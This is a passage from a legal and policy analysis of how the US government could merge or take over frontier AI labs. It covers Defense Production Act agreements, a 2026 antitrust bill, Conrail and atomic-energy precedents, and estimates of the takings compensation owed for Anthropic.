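Setting up such an agreement can take months, as it did during the pandemic in 2020. President Trump delegated the power to make such agreements to his health and homeland security secretaries on March 27. The Federal Emergency Management Agency held a public meeting in May, and the agreement, which covered making and distributing medical supplies, took effect on August 17. Companies still needed a detailed plan of action before they could coordinate much under it. The first plan, for protective equipment, followed on December 7, more than eight months after the delegation.

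A second attempt could go faster, because officials were using the procedure for a new purpose and the statute's minimum periods add up to only a few weeks. The Justice Department also had a quicker method. On April 4 it sent five medical distributors a letter saying it did not intend to challenge their joint work with the government. Like Biddle's clearance, the letter came within days, but it bound only the department.

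Companies can decline to join a voluntary agreement, so the government has to make joining worthwhile. The Maritime Administration has had an agreement since the 1990s that lets competing shipping lines plan how they would carry military cargo in a war, and members get preference for the Pentagon's peacetime business. A similar agreement could let Amazon, Google and Microsoft plan which of them would supply chips to a national project. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 suggests that preference for government contracts would not persuade every lab to join.

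A full merger would fit badly. The text does not exclude one, and the defense covers suits under the Clayton Act. But the attorney general would have to find that nothing less drastic would work, and a joint venture or a shared data centre usually would. The rules on monitoring and expiry are also written for participants that remain separate, whereas a merger is meant to be permanent and would leave no separate companies to monitor. Even with immunity from antitrust suits, directors would still need shareholders to approve the merger.

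The same part of the act creates a problem for the bargain in *AI 2027*, because it states that nothing else in the DPA gives anyone a defense under antitrust law. Before the president issued his order, the trailing companies' chief executives negotiated with the government, and in effect with OpenBrain, over closing their projects. The companies could defend what they did afterward as obeying the order, but the earlier talks would be exposed to a lawsuit without an approved voluntary agreement. The 2020 process for such an agreement took several times longer than the scenario's whole merger.

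### The 2026 bill for AI labs

Congress is considering an antitrust exemption that would let labs act without an official's invitation. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on July 23, 2026, with a matching bill in the House. The legislation covers risks such as theft by foreign adversaries, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself.

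The immediate reason for the bill is distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, reports that Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. Existing law lets companies share information about cyberattacks, but no equivalent law covers threats to AI models. Google and the advocacy group Encode AI support the bill.

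The bill would also protect agreements among labs to delay or limit the training or release of AI, provided they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and of what they planned to restrict. They would not need its approval. An earlier version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, protected exchanges of information about such delays, whereas the July bill protects the agreements themselves. The change matters because, as Lawfare notes, Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

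Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation, including the pooling of resources. The opposing concern is that labs would use safety as an excuse to form a cartel. Leading labs could agree on limits that hurt smaller competitors more than themselves, or agree to delay expensive products. The rubber programme attracted the same suspicion. In July 1942 Thurman Arnold, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, warned that officials tied to a group of oil companies appeared to be steering the programme against outsiders. Solo found no conspiracy, but he did find that the large companies dominated the programme because nobody in government knew enough to direct it.

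The bill's drafters have tried to address this worry. A company claiming the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. The attorney general could still seek an injunction if the cooperation seemed likely to increase the risks overall, and private parties could sue over anything outside the exemption. These safeguards might discourage the cooperation the bill is meant to encourage, because almost any pause affects a lab's profits and its lawyers could not be sure that a judge would find the commercial motive insubstantial.

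The exemption would cover less consolidation than it first appears to. Its definition of "assistance" includes hardware and personnel, so one lab could lend another chips to test a dangerous model. Four labs might be allowed to agree to stop training while a fifth continued, if they could show that safety was the only real reason. But the bill would not protect them if they sold their compute to the fifth lab to help it move faster, which is the purpose of the merger in *AI 2027*.

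## Conrail and the route through Congress

Existing law lacks a clear power to take one lab's computers, money to pay for them and full protection from antitrust suits. A new act of Congress could supply all three. Congress did something similar in the 1970s, when it merged bankrupt railroads in the Northeast and Midwest into the Consolidated Rail Corporation, or Conrail. This is probably the closest American precedent for merging rival companies by statute. Conrail began running trains 27 months after the president signed the act creating it, and the largest claim for payment took over four more years to settle.

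### From bankruptcy to the first trains

Penn Central, the largest of the railroads, was formed by a merger of two rivals in 1968 and went bankrupt in June 1970. By 1973 several of its neighbors were also bankrupt, and together the bankrupt railroads carried nearly half of the rail traffic in their territory (Dayton 1986, *Economic Viability of Conrail*, Congressional Budget Office). Ordinary bankruptcy law offered no quick way to redesign the whole network or put federal money into it.

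The House passed a rail rescue bill on November 8, 1973. The next day, Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar called the bill far too expensive (Brinegar, 1973, *Statement by Secretary of Transportation Claude S. Brinegar on the House Passage*). The House approved the final version by 284 votes to 59 on December 20 (Voteview, 1973, *93rd Congress > House > Vote 533*), and President Richard Nixon signed it on January 2, 1974. The act allowed up to $1.5 billion in federally guaranteed borrowing and more than $500 million in direct payments. Nixon said this met his condition that the burden on taxpayers be "minimal and finite" (Nixon, 1974, *Statement on Signing the Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973*).

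The act created a planning agency, the United States Railway Association, to decide which lines Conrail would take over. The agency sent its *Final System Plan* to Congress on July 26, 1975. The plan would take effect unless either chamber rejected it within 60 days of session.

Penn Central's investors had already sued. They objected that the act made the railroad keep running at a loss while the agency drew up its plan, and that investors would then be paid for their property largely in Conrail shares, which might be worthless. A district court agreed with the first complaint and barred the agency from certifying the plan. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by seven votes to two in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974). An older law, the Tucker Act, lets owners sue the United States for money the Constitution entitles them to. The Court found that Congress had not withdrawn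 this right, so investors could recover any shortfall later and had no need to stop the transfer.

That reasoning would help a government taking over AI labs. Congress had not authorized the seizure of the steel mills in 1952. If it authorized a taking of AI labs and let the owners sue for payment, a judge would have much less reason to halt it.

After sending Congress the plan, the agency had just over eight months to prepare the transfer. Hand (2026), who helped run that work, recalls it in *Countdown to ConRail*. The agency had to specify more than 1,250 places where it would cut a line from the network, and rule on more than 8,000 parcels of land that the bankrupt companies wanted to keep. It did not have time to describe everything that Conrail would receive, so, over its lawyers' objections, it transferred all of a railroad's property in each area except the parcels it listed. Even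 so, the land alone required more than 480 deeds. White House papers in the Ford Library (1976) show that Congress was still passing technical corrections in the last days before the handover. Conrail opened on April 1, 1976, with more than 99,000 employees and 17,000 miles of route.

A compute pool could avoid much of this work if the government took over rental contracts and left the buildings with their owners. It would still need to sort out the claims of lenders, landlords and other customers at each site.

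### What Conrail cost

The planners expected Conrail to be profitable by 1980, but it lost about $1.55 billion between 1976 and 1980. By late 1978 the company forecast that it would need $1.3 billion more than the $2.1 billion Congress had authorized, according to GAO's *Conrail Faces Continuing Problems* (1978). Amounts in the table are not adjusted for inflation.

| Stage | Date | Time since Penn Central's bankruptcy | Money |
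|---|---|---|---|
| Act signed | January 1974 | 3 years 6 months | Up to $1.5 billion in guarantees and over $500 million in payments |
| Plan sent to Congress | July 1975 | 5 years 1 month | Part of $496 million in loans and grants before the merger |
| Conrail opens | April 1976 | 5 years 9 months | $2.1 billion authorized |
| Penn Central settles | November 1980 | 10 years 5 months | $1.46 billion plus interest |
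| First profit | 1981 | About 11 years | $3.28 billion of Conrail securities bought since 1976 |
| Government sells its shares | March 1987 | 16 years 9 months | $1.65 billion received |

The merger alone had not made the combined railroad work, but Conrail recovered after Congress passed laws in 1980 and 1981 that let it set prices more freely, abandon unprofitable lines and give up commuter trains. Its workforce fell from about 100,000 to about 40,000, according to Thompson (1985), a Congressional Research Service brief.

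The federal government had spent $7.4 billion by 1985, by Dayton's count, including $552 million for workers who lost their jobs or took lower pay, more than twice what the 1974 act had allowed. It recovered less than a quarter of its outlay when it sold its 85% stake in Conrail, in what was then the largest initial share offering in American history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Eager Investors Buy Conrail Stock, Drive Up Price* (1987).

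#### The argument over the price

Congress had expected Conrail shares to supply most of the payment to the old railroads. In 1976 it added certificates to guard against a constitutional challenge if the shares fell short. The certificates guaranteed each railroad the net liquidation value of its property, roughly what the owner would have received by closing the business and selling everything. A Special Court created for these cases had to determine that value as of April 1, 1976, and the certificates earned 8% compound interest from that date.

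The government first valued Penn Central's property at about $500 million, while Penn Central demanded about $12 billion. Eizenstat and White (1980), in *Proposed Settlement of Penn Central Litigation*, told President Jimmy Carter that the case was costing the government about $20 million a year. The Justice Department wrote in an attached paper that it did not expect a final decision until the mid-1980s. The government's lawyers thought a judgment above $1.5 billion was more likely than one below it. Penn Central was unlikely to accept less than about $1.36 billion, the amount it needed to pay off all the securities it had issued to its creditors.

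The two sides announced a $1.46 billion settlement three days after the memo, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *1980 briefing for President Carter on the proposed Penn Central settlement*. Interest would have brought this to about $2.1 billion by early 1981. Other disputes continued, and the Special Court was still deciding a suit in August 1994 (*Penn Central Corporation v. United States*).

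The two estimates differed by a factor of 24, even though the property had been in the same business for decades and was losing money. The parties would have far more to disagree about in valuing a frontier lab with fast-growing revenue. But the dispute over the railroad property delayed only the payment, because Conrail had the tracks from the first day.

### The atomic monopoly of 1946

Congress has also put a whole technology under federal ownership. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and made it the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, along with every plant that could produce enough of either for a bomb.

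The lawmaking took nearly a year. The Army helped draft the first proposal, the May-Johnson bill. Scientists who had built the bomb campaigned against it, and Congress and eventually President Harry Truman rejected it because it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Senator Brien McMahon's rival bill put civilians in charge. In *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill*, Truman asked Congress to act "with utmost speed". McMahon's committee reported the bill in April 1946, the Senate passed it on June 1 and the House passed it on July 20, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Truman signed it on August 1, and the commission took over on January 1, 1947.

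It took this long even though the government already owned the wartime laboratories and factories, and the dispute was mostly about whether soldiers or civilians should run them. No company like Anthropic or Alphabet had shareholders to pay or a business to defend. The 1946 act therefore shows that Congress can create a technological monopoly, but it offers little evidence on whether Congress can take one from private owners. Conrail did involve private owners, but they were bankrupt. The government did not buy out a group of profitable companies under either law.

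### What a statute for a national AI project would need

The two laws still provide models for most of what an AI statute would have to contain.

| Provision | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Rail acts of 1973 and 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to acquire | Title passes to the commission by law, and it can requisition or condemn other property | A court orders the bankrupt railroads to transfer the lines in the plan |
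| Money | Whatever sums Congress finds necessary | Fixed limits, which Congress later raised |
| Compensation | The commission names a sum, and an owner who objects receives half and can sue for more | The Special Court sets the value, with Tucker Act suits for any shortfall |
| Antitrust | No exemption, and no licenses that would foster monopoly | Exemption for actions that follow the plan |
| Security | FBI checks on staff, with penalties up to death for betraying secrets | None |
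| Governing body | Five commissioners, watched by a joint committee of Congress | An 11-member planning board that included industry and labor |

The power to acquire companies would be the hardest part of the Conrail precedent to apply to AI. The Supreme Court upheld the rail act as a bankruptcy law, which is why Congress could pay in shares of doubtful value and leave any shortfall to be settled later. OpenAI and Anthropic are not bankrupt, so Congress would probably have to use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, and owners could insist on full value in cash.

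The drafters would also have to define what the government was taking. In 1946 Congress could name plutonium and uranium. An AI statute might cover any company that uses more than a certain amount of computation to train a model, but Hastings-Woodhouse observes that training compute is a poor measure of capability because it doesn't account for better algorithms. A fixed threshold would soon miss important models, so Congress would have to name the companies or let an agency keep revising the definition, and either choice would invite lawsuits.

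Opponents could use the funding provisions to reopen the whole debate. In 1980 Penn Central refused any settlement that needed another vote in Congress, unless the government added a margin in case Congress cut the sum. The attorney general could still settle because the rail act let the Transportation Department borrow the money from the Treasury and ask Congress to cover the loan afterwards. If an AI statute lacked this arrangement, every large payment would need a new appropriation.

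Antitrust protection would be simpler to write. The *Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973* (1974) exempted the plan from antitrust law in one sentence, and it also waived environmental impact statements for decisions made before the plan took effect. It gave the companies no broader immunity. A similar clause would remove the antitrust obstacle to a merger of labs, including suits by states.

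Security rules could halt a project if they took effect all at once. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 required an FBI investigation before anyone saw restricted data, but people the Army had already cleared could keep working while the FBI investigated them. Most AI researchers have no clearance to carry over, and the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for top-secret work.

One question is who keeps a say in the governing body after a merger. The 1974 act reserved seats on the planning board for nominees of the profitable railroads, unions, governors, cities, shippers and banks. This resembles the bargain in *AI 2027*, where rival executives join the Oversight Committee, but most of the groups on the rail board have no counterpart in that scenario. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that Congress consider protecting project staff who report what they reasonably believe is a danger, without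 requiring them to prove that it is substantial and specific.

Congress could no longer keep the kind of control it had over Conrail. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* that one chamber cannot cancel an executive decision by itself. Thompson quotes Senator John Danforth's conclusion that even a rejection by both chambers, which a later rail law allowed, was invalid without the president's signature. To review a plan for merging the labs, lawmakers would have to require a second statute approving it, which would give opponents another chance to stop it.

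The statute could not make researchers stay, either. The rail act tried to retain workers with job offers, moving expenses and protection for their pay. An AI project would have to compete with what researchers could earn elsewhere. Departures could also do more damage to an AI project than to the railroads, whose tracks kept their value even if some of the staff left during the 27 months of planning.

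### Where opponents could block it

Several committees would claim a bill this broad. In the House, Energy and Commerce handles much of technology policy, Armed Services the military, Judiciary antitrust, and Financial Services the DPA. In the Senate, those subjects belong mainly to Commerce, Armed Services, Judiciary and Banking. The appropriations committees would control the annual funding, and the tax committees might also seek a role. A chair who dislikes a bill can usually delay it by declining to schedule a vote. After the House committees act, the Rules Committee decides whether and how the bill reaches the floor.

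The sale of Conrail illustrates the difficulty, though it was a much smaller question. The Transportation Department chose a buyer, Norfolk Southern, in February 1985. By July, three Senate and two House committees had held hearings. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the sale by 12 votes to 5 in April 1985, but its supporters were still filing motions to end debate in January 1986, according to the Congressional Record index entry *Consolidated Rail Corp* (1986). Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes. Norfolk Southern's offer lapsed in 1986, and the government sold the shares to the public instead.

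Congressional leaders can reduce the number of obstacles. A special Senate committee handled the atomic bill in 1946, and the act sent all later atomic legislation to one joint committee of 18 members. Leaders could also put the funding in a budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. But Senate rules allow opponents to strike provisions that have little to do with the budget, so security rules and an antitrust exemption would probably have to pass as ordinary legislation. The president could veto the final bill, though a president who wanted a national project would be its most important supporter.

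### What Congress is considering now

The best-known official call for a national project came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In its 2024 report, which Hastings-Woodhouse quotes, the commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The commission can only make recommendations to Congress, which has not passed a law creating such a program.

The most sweeping AI bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would stop the AI race rather than organize it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to a November article in Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The department's job under the bill would be to enforce the ban, though it could conceivably run a national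 project one day.

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would leave the labs private and give the government limited powers over them. The Next Web reported that officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the section that overrides state laws. The bipartisan bill from Senators Schiff and Banks would let labs cooperate on safety as separate companies.

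The annual defense bill is a more plausible vehicle for a national project because Congress passes one every year and members attach unrelated measures to it. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Madeline Field (2026) found that both chambers were using the current versions to try to check the Pentagon's power over policy. The Senate's version would restrict officials' travel until they met certain objectives. This does not suggest that Congress is eager to let the Pentagon run an industry, and lawmakers would probably attach many conditions to such a large grant of power.

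None of these proposals would merge labs or pool their compute. Any that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the members elected in November take office, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Casar has said that a ban on AI that builds better AI should be a priority for the new Congress, but such a ban would restrict the labs' research rather than combine it.

### Whether a crisis could compress it into days

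Frightened lawmakers have sometimes acted within days, which partly supports the argument that ordinary legislative history is irrelevant to how fast a merger could happen. On March 9, 1933, during a banking panic, Congress received and passed the Emergency Banking Act, and President Franklin Roosevelt signed it that evening. The act approved his closure of the banks, allowed the government to put national banks under conservators and let it buy bank shares. In 2001 Congress authorized military force three days after the September 11 attacks. In 2022 Congress imposed a labor contract on the freight railroads and on unions that had voted against it, and President Joe Biden signed the law four days after requesting it.

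Even an alarmed Congress may vote down an emergency bill, however. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to rescue the banks, and nine days later the House rejected the bill by 228 to 205. Congress passed a revised version that week, after stock prices had plunged. The financial industry wanted that money, whereas profitable AI companies would have strong reasons to fight a law that closed them, unless it offered their owners something better.

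The laws Congress passed fastest were also simple. They approved something the president had already done, released money or imposed terms that negotiators had already written. Congress could write an equally simple law for AI, with one page letting the president take control of named data centres, pay the owners later and ignore antitrust law. Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads under a brief clause in an army funding bill. If Congress passed the AI law in a week, the legal side of the merger in *AI 2027* would fit easily into the scenario's timetable. The Conrail ruling suggests that judges might then let the government proceed while the owners sued for money.

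But a faster Congress would not have saved much time in creating Conrail. Only 55 days passed between the House's first vote on the rail bill and Nixon's signature. The planning agency then spent almost 19 months deciding what the merged company should contain, and another eight preparing the transfer. A government in a hurry could take control first and plan afterwards, as Wilson did. It would then be responsible for running the labs while it decided which models to keep, whose research to continue and which customers to cut off.

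## What the government would owe for taking Anthropic

Congress could let the president take over an AI company in a week and leave the courts to settle the price afterwards. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, which normally means what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. Although Anthropic's shares trade every day, the compensation could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than $2 trillion, depending on what the government takes.

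### When an order becomes a taking

The government has to pay when it physically takes something, whether land or goods. Federal rules once made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices up. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking. The growers had kept a right to any profit the government made on the raisins, which was sometimes nothing, but the Court ruled that the government still had to pay. An order to hand over chips would also be a taking, and an uncertain share in a national project's profits would not be sufficient payment.

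Owners usually lose claims for compensation when a rule only restricts how they use their property. Courts weigh the rule's economic effect, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. This test comes from Penn Central's 1978 case over Grand Central Terminal.

A wartime case closely resembles the closures in *AI 2027*. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered gold mines to shut so that their miners and equipment could go to more essential work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation because the government had never taken possession of the mines. If a president ordered the trailing labs to stop work on AGI, the government might likewise owe them nothing for the order itself, however far their shares fell. The labs could answer that their loss would be more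 lasting, because a mine still has its gold when it reopens but a lab that stops for a year may never catch up.

If the government transferred the labs' own computers to OpenBrain, it would have to pay for them. OpenBrain's status as a private company probably wouldn't prevent the transfer, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Kelo v. New London* (2005) that a city could take homes for a private development that served a public purpose.

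### How the sum changes with the property

If the government takes a whole company, it owes the market value of the business, including its reputation and customers. That price would also include the value of the knowledge in researchers' heads, which the government cannot condemn. This tacit knowledge is a main theme of *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay by jhallard prompted by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. If the researchers resigned the next day, the government would still owe the full price.

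An occupation costs less, but courts have measured the amount owed in two ways. In 1943 the government ran Pewee Coal's mine for five and a half months to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court later ruled that the government had to cover $2,241.26 of the mine's losses, the part caused by a wage increase it had approved. Four justices would have made the government bear all the losses of any business it takes over and runs.

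In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Army had taken over an Omaha laundry for more than three years to wash soldiers' clothes, and it offered rent for the plant. The Supreme Court said the owners could also claim for lost customers, because they couldn't set up elsewhere while they waited to get their laundry back. A lab that the government seized temporarily would be in the same position. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills for computing power stay fixed.

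Taking only the compute contracts could cost the government even less. During the First World War, it took over a company's contract for a ship under construction. The Supreme Court held in 1924 that the government had taken the company's rights under the contract and owed their value. That value is the difference between what the ship was worth and what the company still had to pay for it. If Anthropic rents chips at the going rate, its contracts are worth very little by this measure, even though it can't run Claude without them.

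The government might avoid even that payment by giving its order to the cloud company instead. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output for a year. Omnia had a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price, but it recovered nothing because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. If an allocation order sent Amazon's chips to a national project, Anthropic could likewise recover nothing for losing its contracted access to them.

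Anthropic would rely on a 1931 case in which the government requisitioned a power company's electricity at Niagara Falls. This cut off water that a paper mill had a right to use, and the Court made the government pay the mill. Anthropic's best claim would be for data centres it leases for itself. Forlini reports that Anthropic has agreed to $125.2 billion in rent over five years for its own data-centre scheme. A general promise to spend money with Amazon looks more like Omnia's steel contract.

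A separate federal statute lets the government and its contractors use any patented invention without permission. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot stop the use.

Trade secrets matter more to AI labs, and the Supreme Court recognized them as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given test data on its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could use the data to assess competitors' products. The Court held that such use could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality, but not if it had applied for permission to sell a pesticide knowing that the agency might use or disclose the data.

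Congress might therefore try to make disclosure a condition of selling advanced AI. But in *Horne* the Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special government benefit, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A judge may have to decide whether a frontier model is more like raisins or a dangerous pesticide.

In one of the first cases, xAI has claimed that a California law requiring companies to describe their training data takes its trade secrets without payment. According to Lawfare, a federal judge refused on March 4 to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such high-level disclosures threatened any secrets, and xAI has appealed. An order to give a rival the full training method would give the lab a much stronger case. Since much of a lab's value depends on such secrets, the compensation could approach the price of the company.

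### A worked example

Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, November 19, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). That valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, implying roughly 18 billion shares. By December 3 the closing price was $121.04, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic上演大反转* (快科技, 2026). At that price the company is worth about $2.18 trillion.

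Some reports use a smaller share count. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gives a value of $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share, which implies about 13.2 billion shares, while ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gives nearly $2.2 trillion for the same day. The larger count presumably includes employees' stock and other rights that have not yet become ordinary shares. A buyer of the whole company would have to pay for most of those, so the larger count is a better basis for estimating the price. Using the smaller count, the price would be $1.6 trillion.

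If the government bought Anthropic by paying $121.04 for each of 18 billion shares, with no premium, the bill would be $2.18 trillion. The government would also acquire Anthropic's cash, which was $131.9 billion at the end of September, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Anthropic then raised another $117.6 billion, before fees, from its listing and the private sale of shares alongside it. Subtracting both sums leaves a net cost of about $1.93 trillion, ignoring what Anthropic has spent since. Shareholders asked to sell voluntarily would probably want more than the market price, and a 25% premium would raise the gross bill to $2.7 trillion.

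**One-year occupation.** If Anthropic would otherwise have had revenue of $100 billion in the year and a 10% profit margin, its costs would have been $90 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year, and had grown 47% since the previous quarter. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, calculates a 10% margin for the first half of 2026, leaving out stock pay and other non-cash charges.

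If the government used the lab for its own project, and half the revenue disappeared while costs stayed the same, it would have to cover a $40 billion loss and pay the owners the $10 billion of profit they missed, or $50 billion in all. Anthropic's lawyers would ask for much more. They could argue that a fair rent is a normal return on the company's market value, which at 8% would be $174 billion. They could also rely on *Kimball Laundry* to claim for lasting damage. If Anthropic were worth a quarter less when it was returned, that claim would add $545 billion to the $50 billion, for a total of about $595 billion.

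If the government took only Anthropic's compute contracts, it would have to pay the suppliers, and it would owe Anthropic the amount by which market rents exceed the contract price. Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030. If the government took over that half with the suppliers' consent, and market rents were 20% above the contract price, it would owe Anthropic $90 billion, without discounting for time. If rents were no higher than the contract price, it would owe Anthropic nothing.

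| What the government takes | Owed to Anthropic or its owners | Bills the government takes on |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | $2.18 trillion, or $1.93 trillion net of cash | $901 billion over about 20 years, partly covered by revenue |
| The company for one year | $10 billion to $555 billion | $40 billion of losses |
| Compute contracts to 2030 | Nothing to $90 billion | $452 billion |

The cheapest option could destroy the company, because without its computers Anthropic would lose most of its customers. Its owners might lose nearly $2 trillion and receive at most $90 billion. Courts don't usually compensate a business for the indirect effects of losing a contract. Anthropic would argue that the government had in effect taken the whole company, and judges would take that argument seriously because the gap between the loss and the payment would be so large.

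### The money officials can promise

The Defense Production Act has its own fund, which the Congressional Research Service reports can carry no more than $750 million of uncommitted money from one year to the next. Anthropic's obligations for the twelve months from the end of September come to $70.7 billion, so $750 million would cover about four days of them. H.R. 7688 would raise the cap to $2 billion, enough for about ten days.

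Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the act since 2020, most of it for the pandemic. That equals about 0.6% of Anthropic's current value. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for 2027, including $6.8 billion for chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. If Congress granted the full request and the Pentagon spent it all on Anthropic instead, the money would pay the company's bills for five months or buy 1.4% of its shares.

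Officials cannot simply sign a contract for the rest. The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal employees to commit the government to spending more than Congress has provided, and a knowing and willful violation is punishable by up to two years in prison. An old exception lets the military buy food, fuel, transport and a few other necessities before Congress has appropriated the money, but it does not cover computing power.

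Emergency powers don't solve this problem, because waiving the limit on DPA spending doesn't add money to the fund. In a national emergency, a president can waive the requirement that Congress authorize DPA purchases and subsidies above $50 million by law, as Trump did for several energy projects in April 2026.

When an owner wins a takings case, the Treasury pays from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no upper limit. A president could in theory avoid asking Congress for the money by seizing the company first and losing in court, but the owner can recover only if Congress authorized the taking. In *Hooe v. United States* (1910), officials had used more of a building than Congress had provided rent for, and the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay the difference.

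Judges also hesitate to find such an authorization in vague language. In 1994 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an order requiring telephone companies to let competitors install equipment in their buildings. The court said agencies should not be able to use an unclear statute to expose the Treasury to "massive and unforeseen" liability. Anthropic could cite that case against a broad reading of the DPA's allocation power, and a possible bill of $2 trillion would help its argument.

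### AGI, threats and late payment

The market price already includes some of the gains that investors expect from AGI. Suppose they see a 10% chance that Anthropic will build it and be worth $15 trillion, and a 90% chance that the company will be worth $750 billion. Ignoring interest, they would pay about $2.18 trillion today, more than two-thirds of it for the chance of AGI. The owners could claim that sum, but they couldn't claim $15 trillion even if Anthropic's researchers built AGI the year after the takeover.

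Anthropic might be owed more if it had already made a breakthrough in secret, because the legal test is what a buyer who knew the relevant facts would pay. But the owners could not get more because of the government's own urgent need. In *United States v. Cors* (1949), about a tugboat requisitioned in the Second World War, the Supreme Court excluded from compensation the part of the price that the government's wartime demand had created.

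Senator Bernie Sanders has argued that AI companies built their models from other people's creative work without permission or payment, and that the public should reclaim it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, cited the Takings Clause in response to his plan for AI firms. Writers and artists may well have claims against the labs, but those claims belong to them, not to the public. The claims would reduce the compensation owed for Anthropic only by the amount a buyer would expect to pay on them.

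The government also should not pay less because its own threats lowered the share price. In a 1961 case about land for a reservoir, the Supreme Court said that courts must ignore any fall in value caused by the prospect of the taking. This rule is harder to apply to shares than to farmland. Only about 6% of Anthropic's stock was sold in the public offering, so modest trading can move the price a long way. The price rose from a low of $73.85 on November 25 to $121.04 eight days later, which added about $850 billion to the company's value. If the shares fell after a threat, experts would disagree about how much of the fall the threat had caused. The rule also may not cover a drop caused by lawful regulation, such as a limit on training that applied to every lab.

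The government can pay years after it takes the property, as it did with Penn Central's shareholders and creditors, but owners must already have a reliable way to obtain payment at the time of the taking, and the government owes interest for the delay. At an assumed 5% rate, paying $2.18 trillion a year late would add $109 billion, more than three times the Pentagon's entire Defense Production Act request for 2027.

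### Who would accept token payments

The token payments in *AI 2027* might be legally correct compensation for rental contracts at market prices. But the trailing companies also give up their AGI projects. If Anthropic received $1 billion for everything, its shareholders would get less than six cents for each $121 share.

A company that agrees to accept less than the Constitution would give it has probably lost its claim to the rest. The directors would have to approve the deal. If it disposed of substantially all the company's assets, Delaware law would also require approval from holders of a majority of the voting power. Public investors might be unable to block it because, as Singh notes in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, the listing left them without control.

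Those investors could still sue the directors. Anthropic's board has more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission. The directors could argue that joining a national project made AI safer for everyone. That argument would be much weaker if they received seats on the Oversight Committee, because courts examine a deal far more strictly when directors gain something personally that other shareholders do not. Congress could protect the directors by statute, as it did for the boards of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but shareholders could then argue that the company's consent was not genuine and that the government owed the full price.

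## OpenAI's contracts and ownership as obstacles to a merger

The government could avoid much of the cost of taking a lab if the lab agreed to merge, but a chief executive cannot agree to a merger alone. In *AI 2027*, the president bargains with a handful of company leaders, but a merger of OpenAI would also need a charity's written approval, a shareholder vote, and notice to two state attorneys general. Microsoft would probably keep its rights to OpenAI's models.

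### Who has to agree at OpenAI

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The Foundation also has a veto. In October 2025 OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) to settle the state's review of its restructuring. The agreement requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written approval before it sells material assets or enters a "deemed liquidation event", a term that normally covers a merger in which the old owners lose control. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, and the 21 days don't start until the notice includes all the material facts.

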